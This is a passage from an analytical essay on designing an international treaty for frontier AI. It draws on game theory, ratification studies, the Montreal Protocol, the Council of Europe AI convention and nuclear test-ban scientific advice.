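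Suppose each power gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each then does best by matching its rival, getting 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. A treaty can last without punishments, but each side needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a power thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

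Changing a single payoff, so that racing alone is worth 5, makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Which game applies depends on whether a government would rather win the race than share in a halt. Treasury Secretary Bessent's description of the American lead as a defence fits either preference. Washington might accept strict limits that it could verify if it values the lead only as a defence, but even perfect verification would not be enough if it values the lead for its own sake.

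Intrusive monitoring normally makes a treaty harder to join, but in an assurance game it may be the reason countries join. Wide membership, however, can make each country less sure that all the others will hold back. If a treaty depends on just two powers and each is 95% sure the other will hold back, both are well above the two-thirds threshold. If any one of ten countries could spoil it and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all nine of a country's partners will hold back is only 63%, so all ten might prefer the treaty and still decide to race. This favors a small group only where outsiders cannot spoil the result.

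### Unequal countries and unequal duties

The ten countries in the example are identical, but in reality two countries have most of the frontier developers. Suppose that only two of the ten have anything to restrain. The formula for staying still applies, because it doesn't depend on the number of outsiders. Under that formula, a treaty between the two is self-enforcing at full ambition, with each doing 2 units of restraint instead of 1. Each can see that it would lose by leaving, because a two-party treaty ends when one party leaves.

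The other eight countries also benefit from the two powers' restraint, and if the powers took those benefits into account, they would do 10 each instead of 2. The increase would cost the powers a combined 64, net of their own gains, and would bring the other eight a combined 128. The eight could therefore pay the powers to make the change and still be better off. But each of the eight would rather the other seven paid, and Finus notes that payments under real environmental treaties have fallen well behind what members promised.

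Rivalry between the two powers gives them more to gain from a treaty and more reason to insist on verification. Underdal assumed that states do not mind what others gain. Suppose instead that each power also loses 1 for every unit by which its restraint exceeds its rival's, and gains 1 for every unit by which its restraint falls short. Without a treaty, neither power then exercises any restraint. A treaty requiring 2 units of restraint from each is worth four times as much to them as it was without the rivalry, and the gain from cheating unnoticed is also four times as large.

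Differences between countries can also make a wide treaty easier to write, provided that the text lets their obligations differ. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off between wide membership and strict limits comes from a seldom stated assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If two keen states and one reluctant one must all meet a single limit, the reluctant one weakens it for everyone. If each can have its own limit, the keen states have no reason to loosen theirs when the reluctant one joins, because it only wants a looser limit for itself.

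His main example has five states that share a pollution problem. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. One of the first four proposes a treaty. If it includes all five states, the total falls to about 2.2. The fifth state gets lenient terms and cuts only to 1.34, while three of the others cut to 0.11 each. If the treaty leaves out the fifth state, the total is about 3.5, and those three cut only to 0.33 each. Only the proposer cuts slightly more in the smaller treaty. Gilligan also points to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, whose founders did not turn countries away for being too protectionist.

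Gilligan's argument is weakest in explaining why the fifth state would sign. By his own figures, that state would do better outside the four-member treaty than inside the five-member one. It signs because, under the rules of his model, a refusal by any invited state defeats the proposal and sends everyone back to bargaining, with no restraint in the meantime. Gilligan acknowledges that this removes the incentive to free-ride and calls it a limitation. Much the same threat would have held all ten countries at full ambition in the earlier example, and it is open to the same doubt here, since four willing states might go ahead without the fifth. Gilligan has shown that adding a reluctant member need not weaken the duties of the rest, but whether that member would join is a separate question.

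In an AI treaty, some duties could easily differ by country, such as payments into a common fund or the date by which national testing laws must be ready. But a ban on building a certain kind of system must be the same for every country to work as a ban. Giving a reluctant power a looser compute threshold would do little harm if the total risk is just the sum of each country's contribution. If a single developer can cause a catastrophe, however, the looser threshold would leave that danger in place in the country that received it.

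### What the ratification records show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the supposed trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all of them open to every country. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets, enforcement or financial help for members, and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. Their statistical model controlled for how many years each treaty had been open, its subject, and whether it dealt with a global or domestic good.

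Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with specific targets had 30% fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties without them. They found no statistically significant difference for treaties with monitoring and enforcement provisions. Treaties with provisions for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications, and those with technical or financial assistance open to all members had 79% more. Treaties that offered assistance specifically to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as treaties that offered none. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

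This is encouraging, but less so than it looks. They recorded only whether a feature was present, and they accept that many enforcement provisions may be too weak to deter anyone. We therefore can't infer much from the result for monitoring and enforcement about how states would react to inspectors inside their companies' data centres. The figure for assistance probably overstates its effect, because negotiators tend to include assistance in treaties that need many poor countries as members, and some of those countries might have ratified anyway.

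The sample includes only treaties that governments managed to conclude. Where strict targets would have driven states away, negotiators may have softened them, or the talks may have failed and left no treaty to count. Bernauer and colleagues recognise this and think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states from joining.

A further difficulty for AI is that a count of ratifications gives every country the same weight. Bernauer and colleagues repeated the analysis for groups of countries divided by population, income and type of government, and the main results held up. Even so, whether a treaty that lost 30% of its possible members succeeded could depend on whether both leading AI powers were among those that remained.

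The promises in a treaty's text, which are all that Bernauer and colleagues measured, may also be a poor guide to how much its members actually cooperate. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the 1947 trade agreement and its successor, the World Trade Organization, therefore measures depth by how much more the members trade with one another.

In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that when a large group of states negotiates its first trade agreement, its members want different things, which discourages deep cooperation. Chacha and Nussipov expect no such trade-off between breadth and depth in follow-up agreements. A treaty on advanced AI would be a first agreement, among states that have not yet settled whether they want limits at all.

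## How did the ozone treaty become both strict and nearly universal?

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a treaty can't have both strict limits and wide membership. It too was a first agreement on limits, among governments that had argued for years about whether they wanted any. The 1987 treaty required its richer members to halve their use of five chemicals. Within three years they had agreed to stop using them almost entirely, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

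### From research to a phase-out

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, drift up to the ozone and release chlorine that destroys it. CFCs were cheap and non-toxic and did not burn, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978 and wanted other countries to follow, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Talks began in 1981, but the two sides still disagreed when governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. The convention committed governments to cooperate on research and included rules for adding protocols, but it did not limit any chemical.

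Soon afterwards, British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments concluded the Protocol on 16 September 1987. The original text, in the UK Treaty Series' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are used to put out fires. Developed countries had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The 50% cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the members voting, who together accounted for two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A reluctant minority could therefore not stop it, which is the shift in veto power that Hovi and Sprinz describe.

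Members tightened the schedule in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, and they kept adding chemicals. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes their progress after ten years.

| Chemicals | First limit for developed countries | Phase-out for developed countries, as of 1997 | Phase-out for developing countries, as of 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
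| Five main CFCs | 50% cut from 1998 | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Three main halons | Freeze from 1992 | End of 1993 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Freeze in 1993 | End of 1995 | 2015 |
| HCFCs, a partial substitute for CFCs | Freeze from 1996 | 2030 | 2040 |

In 2007 members sped up the phase-out of HCFCs. In Kigali in 2016 they added HFCs to the treaty. HFCs, which also replaced CFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

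### How members tightened the limits

The 1987 text required members to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, and to convene panels of experts before each review. At their first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, they endorsed four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. One panel could thus tell delegates how much ozone a schedule would save, and another whether industry could meet it. The panels' first joint report called a complete and timely phase-out "of paramount importance", and members agreed on one in London the next year. But Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that the main producers had by then committed themselves to an eventual phase-out, so it is hard to say how much the report influenced the decision.

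A 1993 decision is a clearer case of experts settling a question. The Protocol required members to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. The technology and economics panel found that detecting the traces would be very expensive, if it was possible at all, and members dropped the idea. Members follow the panel's advice less closely on funding. In November 2026 the panel estimated developing countries' needs for 2027–29 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. Members agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

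Members could act quickly on the panels' findings through a procedure called adjustment, which lets them change the size or date of a cut without ratification if the chemical is already on the Protocol's lists. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, and in the original text that majority also had to represent half of total consumption. The new limit binds every member, including any that voted against it, six months after the official notice. As of 1997, members had in practice decided by consensus, though a lone objector presumably bargained less hard knowing that the others could outvote it. The later text in PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) replaces the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and other countries, so neither group can impose a cut on the other.

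Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which each member must ratify. In September 1997, members adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. The adjustments took effect for everyone in June 1998, but the amendment took effect only in November 1999, and only for members that had ratified it. By late 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified its London amendment and 72 the later Copenhagen amendment.

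### Why almost every country joined

The Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two thirds of 1986 consumption, had ratified it. This rule meant that no country had to make cuts while most of its competitors were not bound by the treaty. It also meant that the treaty could hardly take effect without the United States, whose industry used about a third of the world's CFCs. The United States ratified in April 1988. The European Community, Britain and West Germany ratified on 16 December, about two weeks before the earliest date the treaty could take effect.

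Countries that stayed out of the treaty risked losing trade. From January 1990, members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members, and a later ban covered products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when calculating its own consumption, so those exports counted against its limit. This gave exporting countries a reason to press their customers to join.

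Barrett considers these trade rules the main incentive to take part. He argues that the threat was credible because the bans also stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty, which members wanted to prevent anyway. He also says that members never had to impose the bans. The OECD lists the import ban as in force from 1990, so he presumably means that countries joined before the ban did them much harm. The OECD is more cautious about the trade rules' effect because members were also using other inducements.

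The most important of these were time and money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay each cut by ten years. This limit was generous, since it allowed a country of a billion people to use up to 300,000 tonnes a year. The whole world used 276,700 tonnes of CFC-113, the main cleaning solvent, in 1988. Even so, neither China nor India signed. Industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, and developing countries argued that they had not caused the problem.

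The 1987 text had promised only to "facilitate" aid. In London in 1990, the richer members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover China and India, both of which had joined by 1992. Developing and richer countries each hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that approves projects, and a vote passes only if two thirds of each group support it. Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, a modest amount to secure the participation of most of the world.

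The Fund paid out slowly in its first years, and in 1997 African governments complained that imports of used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on outdated technology. But the later deadlines and the money let governments agree on a common goal without agreeing on one timetable. This fits Gilligan's argument for letting members' duties differ.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It resisted regulation for over a decade. In a position statement, DuPont explained that it had expected any damage to come slowly enough to leave time for research. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

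The company said that it had followed the science, and the timing in 1988 supports this claim. On 15 March a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont made its announcement nine days later. Earlier that month it had still said that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace. Science is a weaker explanation for the change in 1986. Two of the company's scientists had concluded that growing production would deplete the ozone layer, but nobody had yet shown what caused the Antarctic hole.

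DuPont's discovery of substitutes for CFCs also helps explain the treaty. The substitutes made a phase-out possible, but someone still had to create demand for them. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, after spending about $70 million on research. It then stopped the work because customers would not pay five to ten times as much for a replacement while CFCs were on sale.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives more weight to profit and the threat of American law. US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the spray-can ban, which didn't apply to their European rivals. By 1986 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency were calling for an immediate 85% cut, and DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. A treaty would at least bind the Europeans too. The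 main CFCs earned little by then, and a treaty would also force customers to buy replacements that only a few large firms could make.

None of these explanations is enough by itself. The agency had already proposed wider rules in 1980, and DuPont had helped to organise a lobby against them. By 1986, however, the ozone hole had alarmed the public and made some regulation look unavoidable. DuPont could then expect either an American law that put it at a disadvantage to foreign competitors or a treaty that opened a market it hoped to lead. It need not have had a major change of heart to choose the treaty, though the scientific findings probably brought its final decision forward.

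The profits were smaller than the company had hoped. Congress taxed producers' windfall profits and limited HCFCs. Electronics firms, which had called CFC-113 essential, switched to water-based cleaning or found they could skip the cleaning. World use of the chemical fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. Falkner takes these firms' speed as evidence that the companies using CFCs shaped the later cuts as much as diplomats did. Refrigerator makers waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement and moved far more slowly.

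### How much of this would carry over to AI

Fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the CFC business, and about as few companies train the most capable AI models. That makes a treaty easier to negotiate and to police. But the leading chemical firms had their headquarters in allied countries, and CFCs were a sideline for some of them. CFCs brought in about 0.5% of the turnover of Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, while frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI.

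An AI treaty could easily copy the ozone treaty's entry-into-force rule, using computing power in place of consumption, but the threshold would have to change. Based on estimates by Pilz and colleagues, a two-thirds threshold would give the United States a veto but allow the treaty to take effect without China. China's estimated share is 15%, so the threshold would have to be above 85% to make its participation necessary too.

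A ban on selling AI chips to non-members could be an even stronger threat than the ozone trade rules, because so few firms make the chips and the machines that produce them. Members would also have their own reason to enforce the ban, since it would keep dangerous training from moving abroad. The threat might well persuade a country that hopes to host data centres, but it would do less to bring in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because the United States designs the leading chips and already restricts their sale to China. Enforcement would also face the problem that the ozone panel met in 1993. Customs officers can stop a chip, but they may be unable to tell that software was written by an illegally trained model, just as they may be unable to tell that a circuit board was cleaned with CFCs.

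The adjustment procedure suits a technology that changes quickly, and some AI treaty proposals copy it. Members could lower a compute threshold within months. They would find it harder to deal with a new method that achieved the same abilities with far less computing power, because covering it would be more like adding a chemical to the ozone treaty than changing a phase-out date. The leading powers would also have to accept in advance that others might outvote them, which the current US government would almost certainly refuse to do.

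The Fund and the ten-year delay would be less useful in an AI treaty. The Fund paid factories to convert, but most countries have no frontier training to give up, and the two powers that do would not sign for a share of $695 million. The delay was tolerable because a few more years of emissions from poorer countries made the ozone problem only somewhat worse. A ten-year exemption from an AI treaty would defeat the treaty's purpose if it covered anyone able to build a catastrophic system.

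*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes Montreal's success to scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives and economic arrangements for those who stood to lose. It overstates the consensus, because governments signed before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. An AI treaty need not wait for complete agreement among experts either. The lack of an alternative is a greater obstacle. People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas kept their food cold, but people who buy access to a frontier model are often paying for the general ability that makes it dangerous. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which cites Montreal as a precedent for halting other work on advanced AI, says that its plan would spare most current AI development. Narrower or older systems could replace frontier models for many purposes, but probably not for the ones that governments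 and investors value most.

Military value makes this harder for AI. The US armed forces used these chemicals themselves and required CFC solvents in the manufacture of electronics they bought, but switching to another solvent gave rivals no advantage. By contrast, a government that gives up the most capable AI may fall behind one that cheats, for example in cyberattacks. Even if every AI company came to want a treaty, as DuPont eventually did, defence ministries could still oppose it.

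Cheating on an AI treaty would also be harder to detect. Scientists can check countries' reports on ozone-depleting chemicals and their replacements by measuring the air. At a meeting in November 2026, the ozone treaty's members were still trying to explain why the atmosphere contained more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than their reports could account for. A training run leaves no such evidence for outsiders to collect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that AI agreements may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. The ozone treaty's members could not even agree at the November meeting on the terms for hosting new air-monitoring stations.

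## What did the first binding AI treaty give up to gain members?

The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention is the only binding treaty on AI that governments have finished negotiating. To attract reluctant states, its drafters let each government choose how to apply it to private companies, and they exempted national security. The five governments that reportedly fought hardest to exclude private companies from the convention all signed it. By late October 2026, none of the five had ratified it, and it was not in force.

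The convention covers issues such as discrimination, privacy, and the use of AI to undermine elections or courts. Because it sets no limits on frontier models, its members negotiated much milder duties than a frontier AI treaty would probably contain.

### Who negotiated, and for how long

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, though every EU country belongs to it. A preparatory committee studied the idea of a treaty from 2019 to 2021. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, then worked on the text from April 2022 to March 2024.

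The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states took part in drafting the convention, according to the adoption notice reproduced in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). That paper comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that attended as an observer. The 11 other states were the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia, the Holy See, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Foreign ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

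The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote in the committee, but they had leverage because most of the leading AI companies are American and the Council wanted a treaty with global reach. The EU also had reason to bargain hard, because it was still writing its AI Act and the European Commission, its negotiator, wanted the two texts to be consistent. In August 2022 the Commission told EU governments to hold off from the talks, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee had planned to finish in the autumn of 2023 but finished in March 2024, after the EU had settled the Act.

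### The duty on private companies

Schneider's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applied to both public and private actors, as did his January 2023 revision. The Council of Europe's July draft, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), no longer mentioned private actors, but it still covered any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever ran it.

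*EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a Euractiv report from June 2023, said the United States had pushed from the start for the convention to bind only public bodies and those acting for them, with support from Britain, Canada and Israel. American negotiators had just proposed a refined version, in which a government could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond the public sector. If it declared nothing, its companies would stay outside the convention. Treaties usually bind a state to everything it does not openly exclude. Euractiv pointed out that the American version would spare a government the embarrassment of announcing an exclusion.

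The Council's secretariat accepted the idea because it wanted as many countries as possible to join, according to Euractiv. An anonymous source added that the Council hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the treaty, as it did for the Council's cybercrime convention. One unnamed source is thin evidence that money was a motive. The Council was open about wanting wide membership, since the committee's mandate called for a treaty that non-members could join.

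By the end of the year delegates had three rival versions of the clause in front of them, in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

- The convention applies to everyone's AI systems equally.
- It applies directly to public authorities, and governments take "appropriate steps" about private ones.
- It applies to everyone, but governments may address the risks from private companies "progressively".

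Negotiators could not agree at their January 2024 meeting on whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that bound companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The European Commission offered a temporary opt-out from some obligations, as National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* describes. Companies would have been covered by default, and a government that wanted to exempt its own would have had to say so publicly.

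Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private companies in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the convention's main chapters to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Neither option is the default, and each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies. Washington got less than it had asked for, because a government cannot leave its companies out entirely. But "appropriate measures" is such a loose standard that a breach would be hard to prove.

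The Council defended the choice as necessary "because of the differences in legal systems around the world". This defence has some merit, because the rights in the US Constitution mostly restrain the government, not private firms, so a treaty that gave companies human rights duties would fit awkwardly into American law. In March, two months before the Council's statement, Hickok and Shattuck (2024) had argued in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* that legal differences need not be an obstacle to full coverage, because the treaty let each country choose its own domestic methods. They also noted that the United States had helped lead work on the OECD's 2019 AI principles. Those principles, though not binding, made no distinction between public and private systems. Hickok and Shattuck wanted to keep the full scope and give reluctant countries extra time or, if necessary,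 specific exceptions.

The EU's data protection supervisor called the treaty's text a "missed opportunity", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*. Angela Müller of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned of "a blank check for Big Tech".

Hickok and Shattuck feared that a narrower treaty would lower protection in every country. The compromise partly avoids this, as Gilligan's argument would suggest, because governments can still bind their companies fully. But it also offers the easier option to every government, including those that might have accepted the stricter duty if it were the only option.

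### The exemption for national security

The 2022 draft excluded only national defence from its scope. It mentioned national security only as one of several grounds on which a law could restrict certain procedural rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft allowed security and defence exceptions to all the main principles, where a country's own law and its international obligations already permitted them.

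Civil society groups objected that summer in a statement on CAIDP's site. They asked governments either not to mention national security or to treat it only as a ground for restrictions that were set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The December draft instead contained four competing exemptions. One protected whatever security measures a government "determines are necessary", which would have let each government decide for itself what was exempt. Three of the four covered only "essential" security interests.

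The adopted text drops the word "essential" from the exemption for national security interests. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect those interests, but the activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The first condition adds little, since states must respect international law anyway. National defence is outside the convention.

This exemption was not due to Washington alone. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* links the exemptions for security, defence and law enforcement to the Commission's effort to align the treaty with the AI Act, which has similar exclusions. European governments might well have kept their security services out of a treaty negotiated only among themselves. The search for members therefore explains the clause on companies much better than it explains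 this one.

According to Hickok and Shattuck, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told delegates that excluding national security from the treaty could make countries more vulnerable to foreign adversaries and give governments an excuse for mass surveillance at home. CAIDP reports that more than 90 organisations and academics signed an open letter against blanket exemptions. The Council gave a reason for the clause on companies in its adoption notice, but not for the clause on security.

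Negotiators also weakened or dropped other duties. The 2022 draft banned some practices, including social scoring to decide who gets essential services and public authorities' use of biometrics to infer people's emotions. Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) no longer included these bans. The final text only requires governments to assess whether they need a ban. The July 2023 draft dropped the January draft's duty to ensure "legal liability" for harm. It also added an exemption for research and development, except where testing could interfere with rights, and the final text kept this exemption. For frontier AI, the exemption may matter more than either of the disputed clauses, because it leaves much of the work inside a developer's laboratory outside the treaty.

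### The dispute over the closed drafting group

In September 2022 the committee gave the detailed drafting to a group that only potential parties could join. Statewatch, citing Euractiv, says the United States had asked for this so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's unnamed sources claimed the committee never formally made this decision, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, wrote it into the minutes as if it had. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) for January describes the change as a decision of the September meeting.

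In January, the committee confirmed that observers would be kept out of the drafting group. CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and other observers had written to Schneider, asking to join the group or at least sit in silently. Four member states supported letting them observe more closely. Schneider replied that civil society, academics and industry had already shaped the preparatory work, and that openness did not mean admitting everyone to every discussion. He also promised to hold a full meeting, with observers present, before and after each drafting session. Observers could propose wording at these meetings, and they would receive the drafting group's proposals, with reasons, within days.

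*The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by three members of CAIDP, contrasted this with the Council's updated privacy convention, which civil society had helped to draft. Schneider's promise does not seem to have lasted. By June, Euractiv expected four or five more drafting meetings but only one full meeting before adoption. Irish Tech News reported that the Council's Secretary General nevertheless praised the "open and inclusive approach" of the drafting when the treaty opened for signature.

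The talks were closed, but Euractiv was quoting the US proposal within days. Letting observers into the room probably would not have changed the outcome, since governments knew what the critics thought and still kept both exemptions. But observers might have learned which governments proposed each of the four security exemptions in the December draft, which lists the options without naming their sponsors.

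### What the concessions bought

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so all three were still missing. At least three months must also pass after the last required ratification, so the convention cannot be in force in December 2026.

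This threshold is low enough that ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which have all signed, would satisfy the requirement for Council members. Unlike the ozone treaty, the convention can take effect without any country important to the AI industry, and it has no trade penalties for countries that stay out. The delay is therefore more likely due to governments feeling little urgency than to a demanding entry-into-force rule.

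The states that the concession on companies was meant to attract all signed. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Of the other non-members in the talks (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), only Uruguay signed. This is consistent with the concession having worked but does not prove it, because a government that already intends to sign has the most reason to fight over the wording and may be bluffing when it threatens to walk away.

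The EU accepted a weaker text largely to gain these five countries. All five signed, but more than two years after the treaty opened for signature, none had become a party. President Biden's administration signed for the United States less than five months before it left office, and Trump's has rejected global AI rules, so American ratification looks very unlikely before 2029. The other four could ratify without the United States.

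Only three signatories had filed declarations on private companies:

| Signatory | Declaration on private companies | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Will apply the convention's main chapters to them | No |
| EU | Will apply the main chapters through its AI Act | Yes |
| Ukraine | Will take "other appropriate measures" | No |

None of the five governments that pressed for flexibility appears in the table, though they can still declare a choice when they ratify. Only Ukraine has taken the looser option so far, and press accounts do not name it among the countries that asked for that option. The EU's declaration also shows that the treaty is not very stringent for the only signatory to have ratified it. The EU had passed the AI Act before it signed, so the convention requires it to do roughly what it was going to do anyway.

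A treaty on frontier AI could not easily copy the clause on companies. A country that protects its citizens' privacy gains something even if its neighbour doesn't require companies to do the same. With frontier AI, letting one government regulate its developers lightly could be as risky as giving it a looser compute threshold. The exemptions for defence and research would add to the risk, because the most dangerous systems are likely to appear first in armed forces and company laboratories.

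The convention also provides no evidence about what would lead China to join a treaty, because China did not take part. The preamble refers to cooperation with states that share the Council's values, and one bracketed passage in the December 2023 draft condemned "some States" for using AI for repressive purposes. Negotiators who needed China to sign could hardly have started from that text.

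## How can scientific advice enter the talks?

Delegates to talks on frontier AI would have to agree on what certain models can do, whereas the Council of Europe's negotiators could write duties on privacy or discrimination without first agreeing on any measurement. Few of the delegates could test a model, and several would have a stake in the answer. Governments have faced this difficulty before, in talks on nuclear tests, seabed mining and the climate. They have sent experts to meet before the talks, had experts work alongside the negotiators for years, given delegates a shared computer model, and set up a permanent panel.

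### Experts who met first: Geneva, 1958

In the 1950s the United States would not agree to stop testing nuclear weapons without a way to detect cheating, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban before any inspections. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out how to detect tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviet Union saw the scientists' meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the United States wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

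Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva for seven weeks that summer. They had the most trouble with underground explosions, because the signals resemble those of small earthquakes and the only nuclear data came from one American test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal, but left open who would decide when to send inspectors.

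Treaty talks opened on 31 October, the same month the United States set off seven more underground explosions. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. The data suggested that small explosions were much harder to identify than the conference had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When scientists from both sides met again in November 1959, they split along national lines, as Barth details in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

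One dispute was about how to fit a line to the data. Both sides wanted to predict an explosion's seismic magnitude, M, from its yield in kilotons, Y. The Americans used all the readings and got M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes, and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but at one kiloton they differ by more than half a unit of magnitude. This difference matters in practice because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000.

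Not all the scientists simply followed their governments. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who strongly supported a ban, hurt his own cause by joining one of its opponents in arguing that a country could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding a bomb in a large cavity. Barth records no Soviet scientist who did the same.

In 1963 governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, and over the next three decades they carried out more than 1,500 of them. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than the United States asked for in 1963. Doubts about seismology were one obstacle to a ban, since they gave its opponents a respectable argument. Other obstacles were the US Defense Department's opposition and the disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union about inspections.

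AI negotiators could easily repeat the mistake of treating early findings as settled. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, treated the 1958 report as binding, so any correction looked like a breach of faith. A conference on AI would have to agree in advance how later tests could change its findings, because a single new model might overturn them within weeks.

### Experts who worked alongside for years

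In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate in detecting seismic events. Under its mandate, the group could design and test a monitoring system, but governments would judge whether the system was good enough to police a ban. This avoided much of the trouble at the 1959 meeting, where scientists had argued about acceptable risk in statistical terms.

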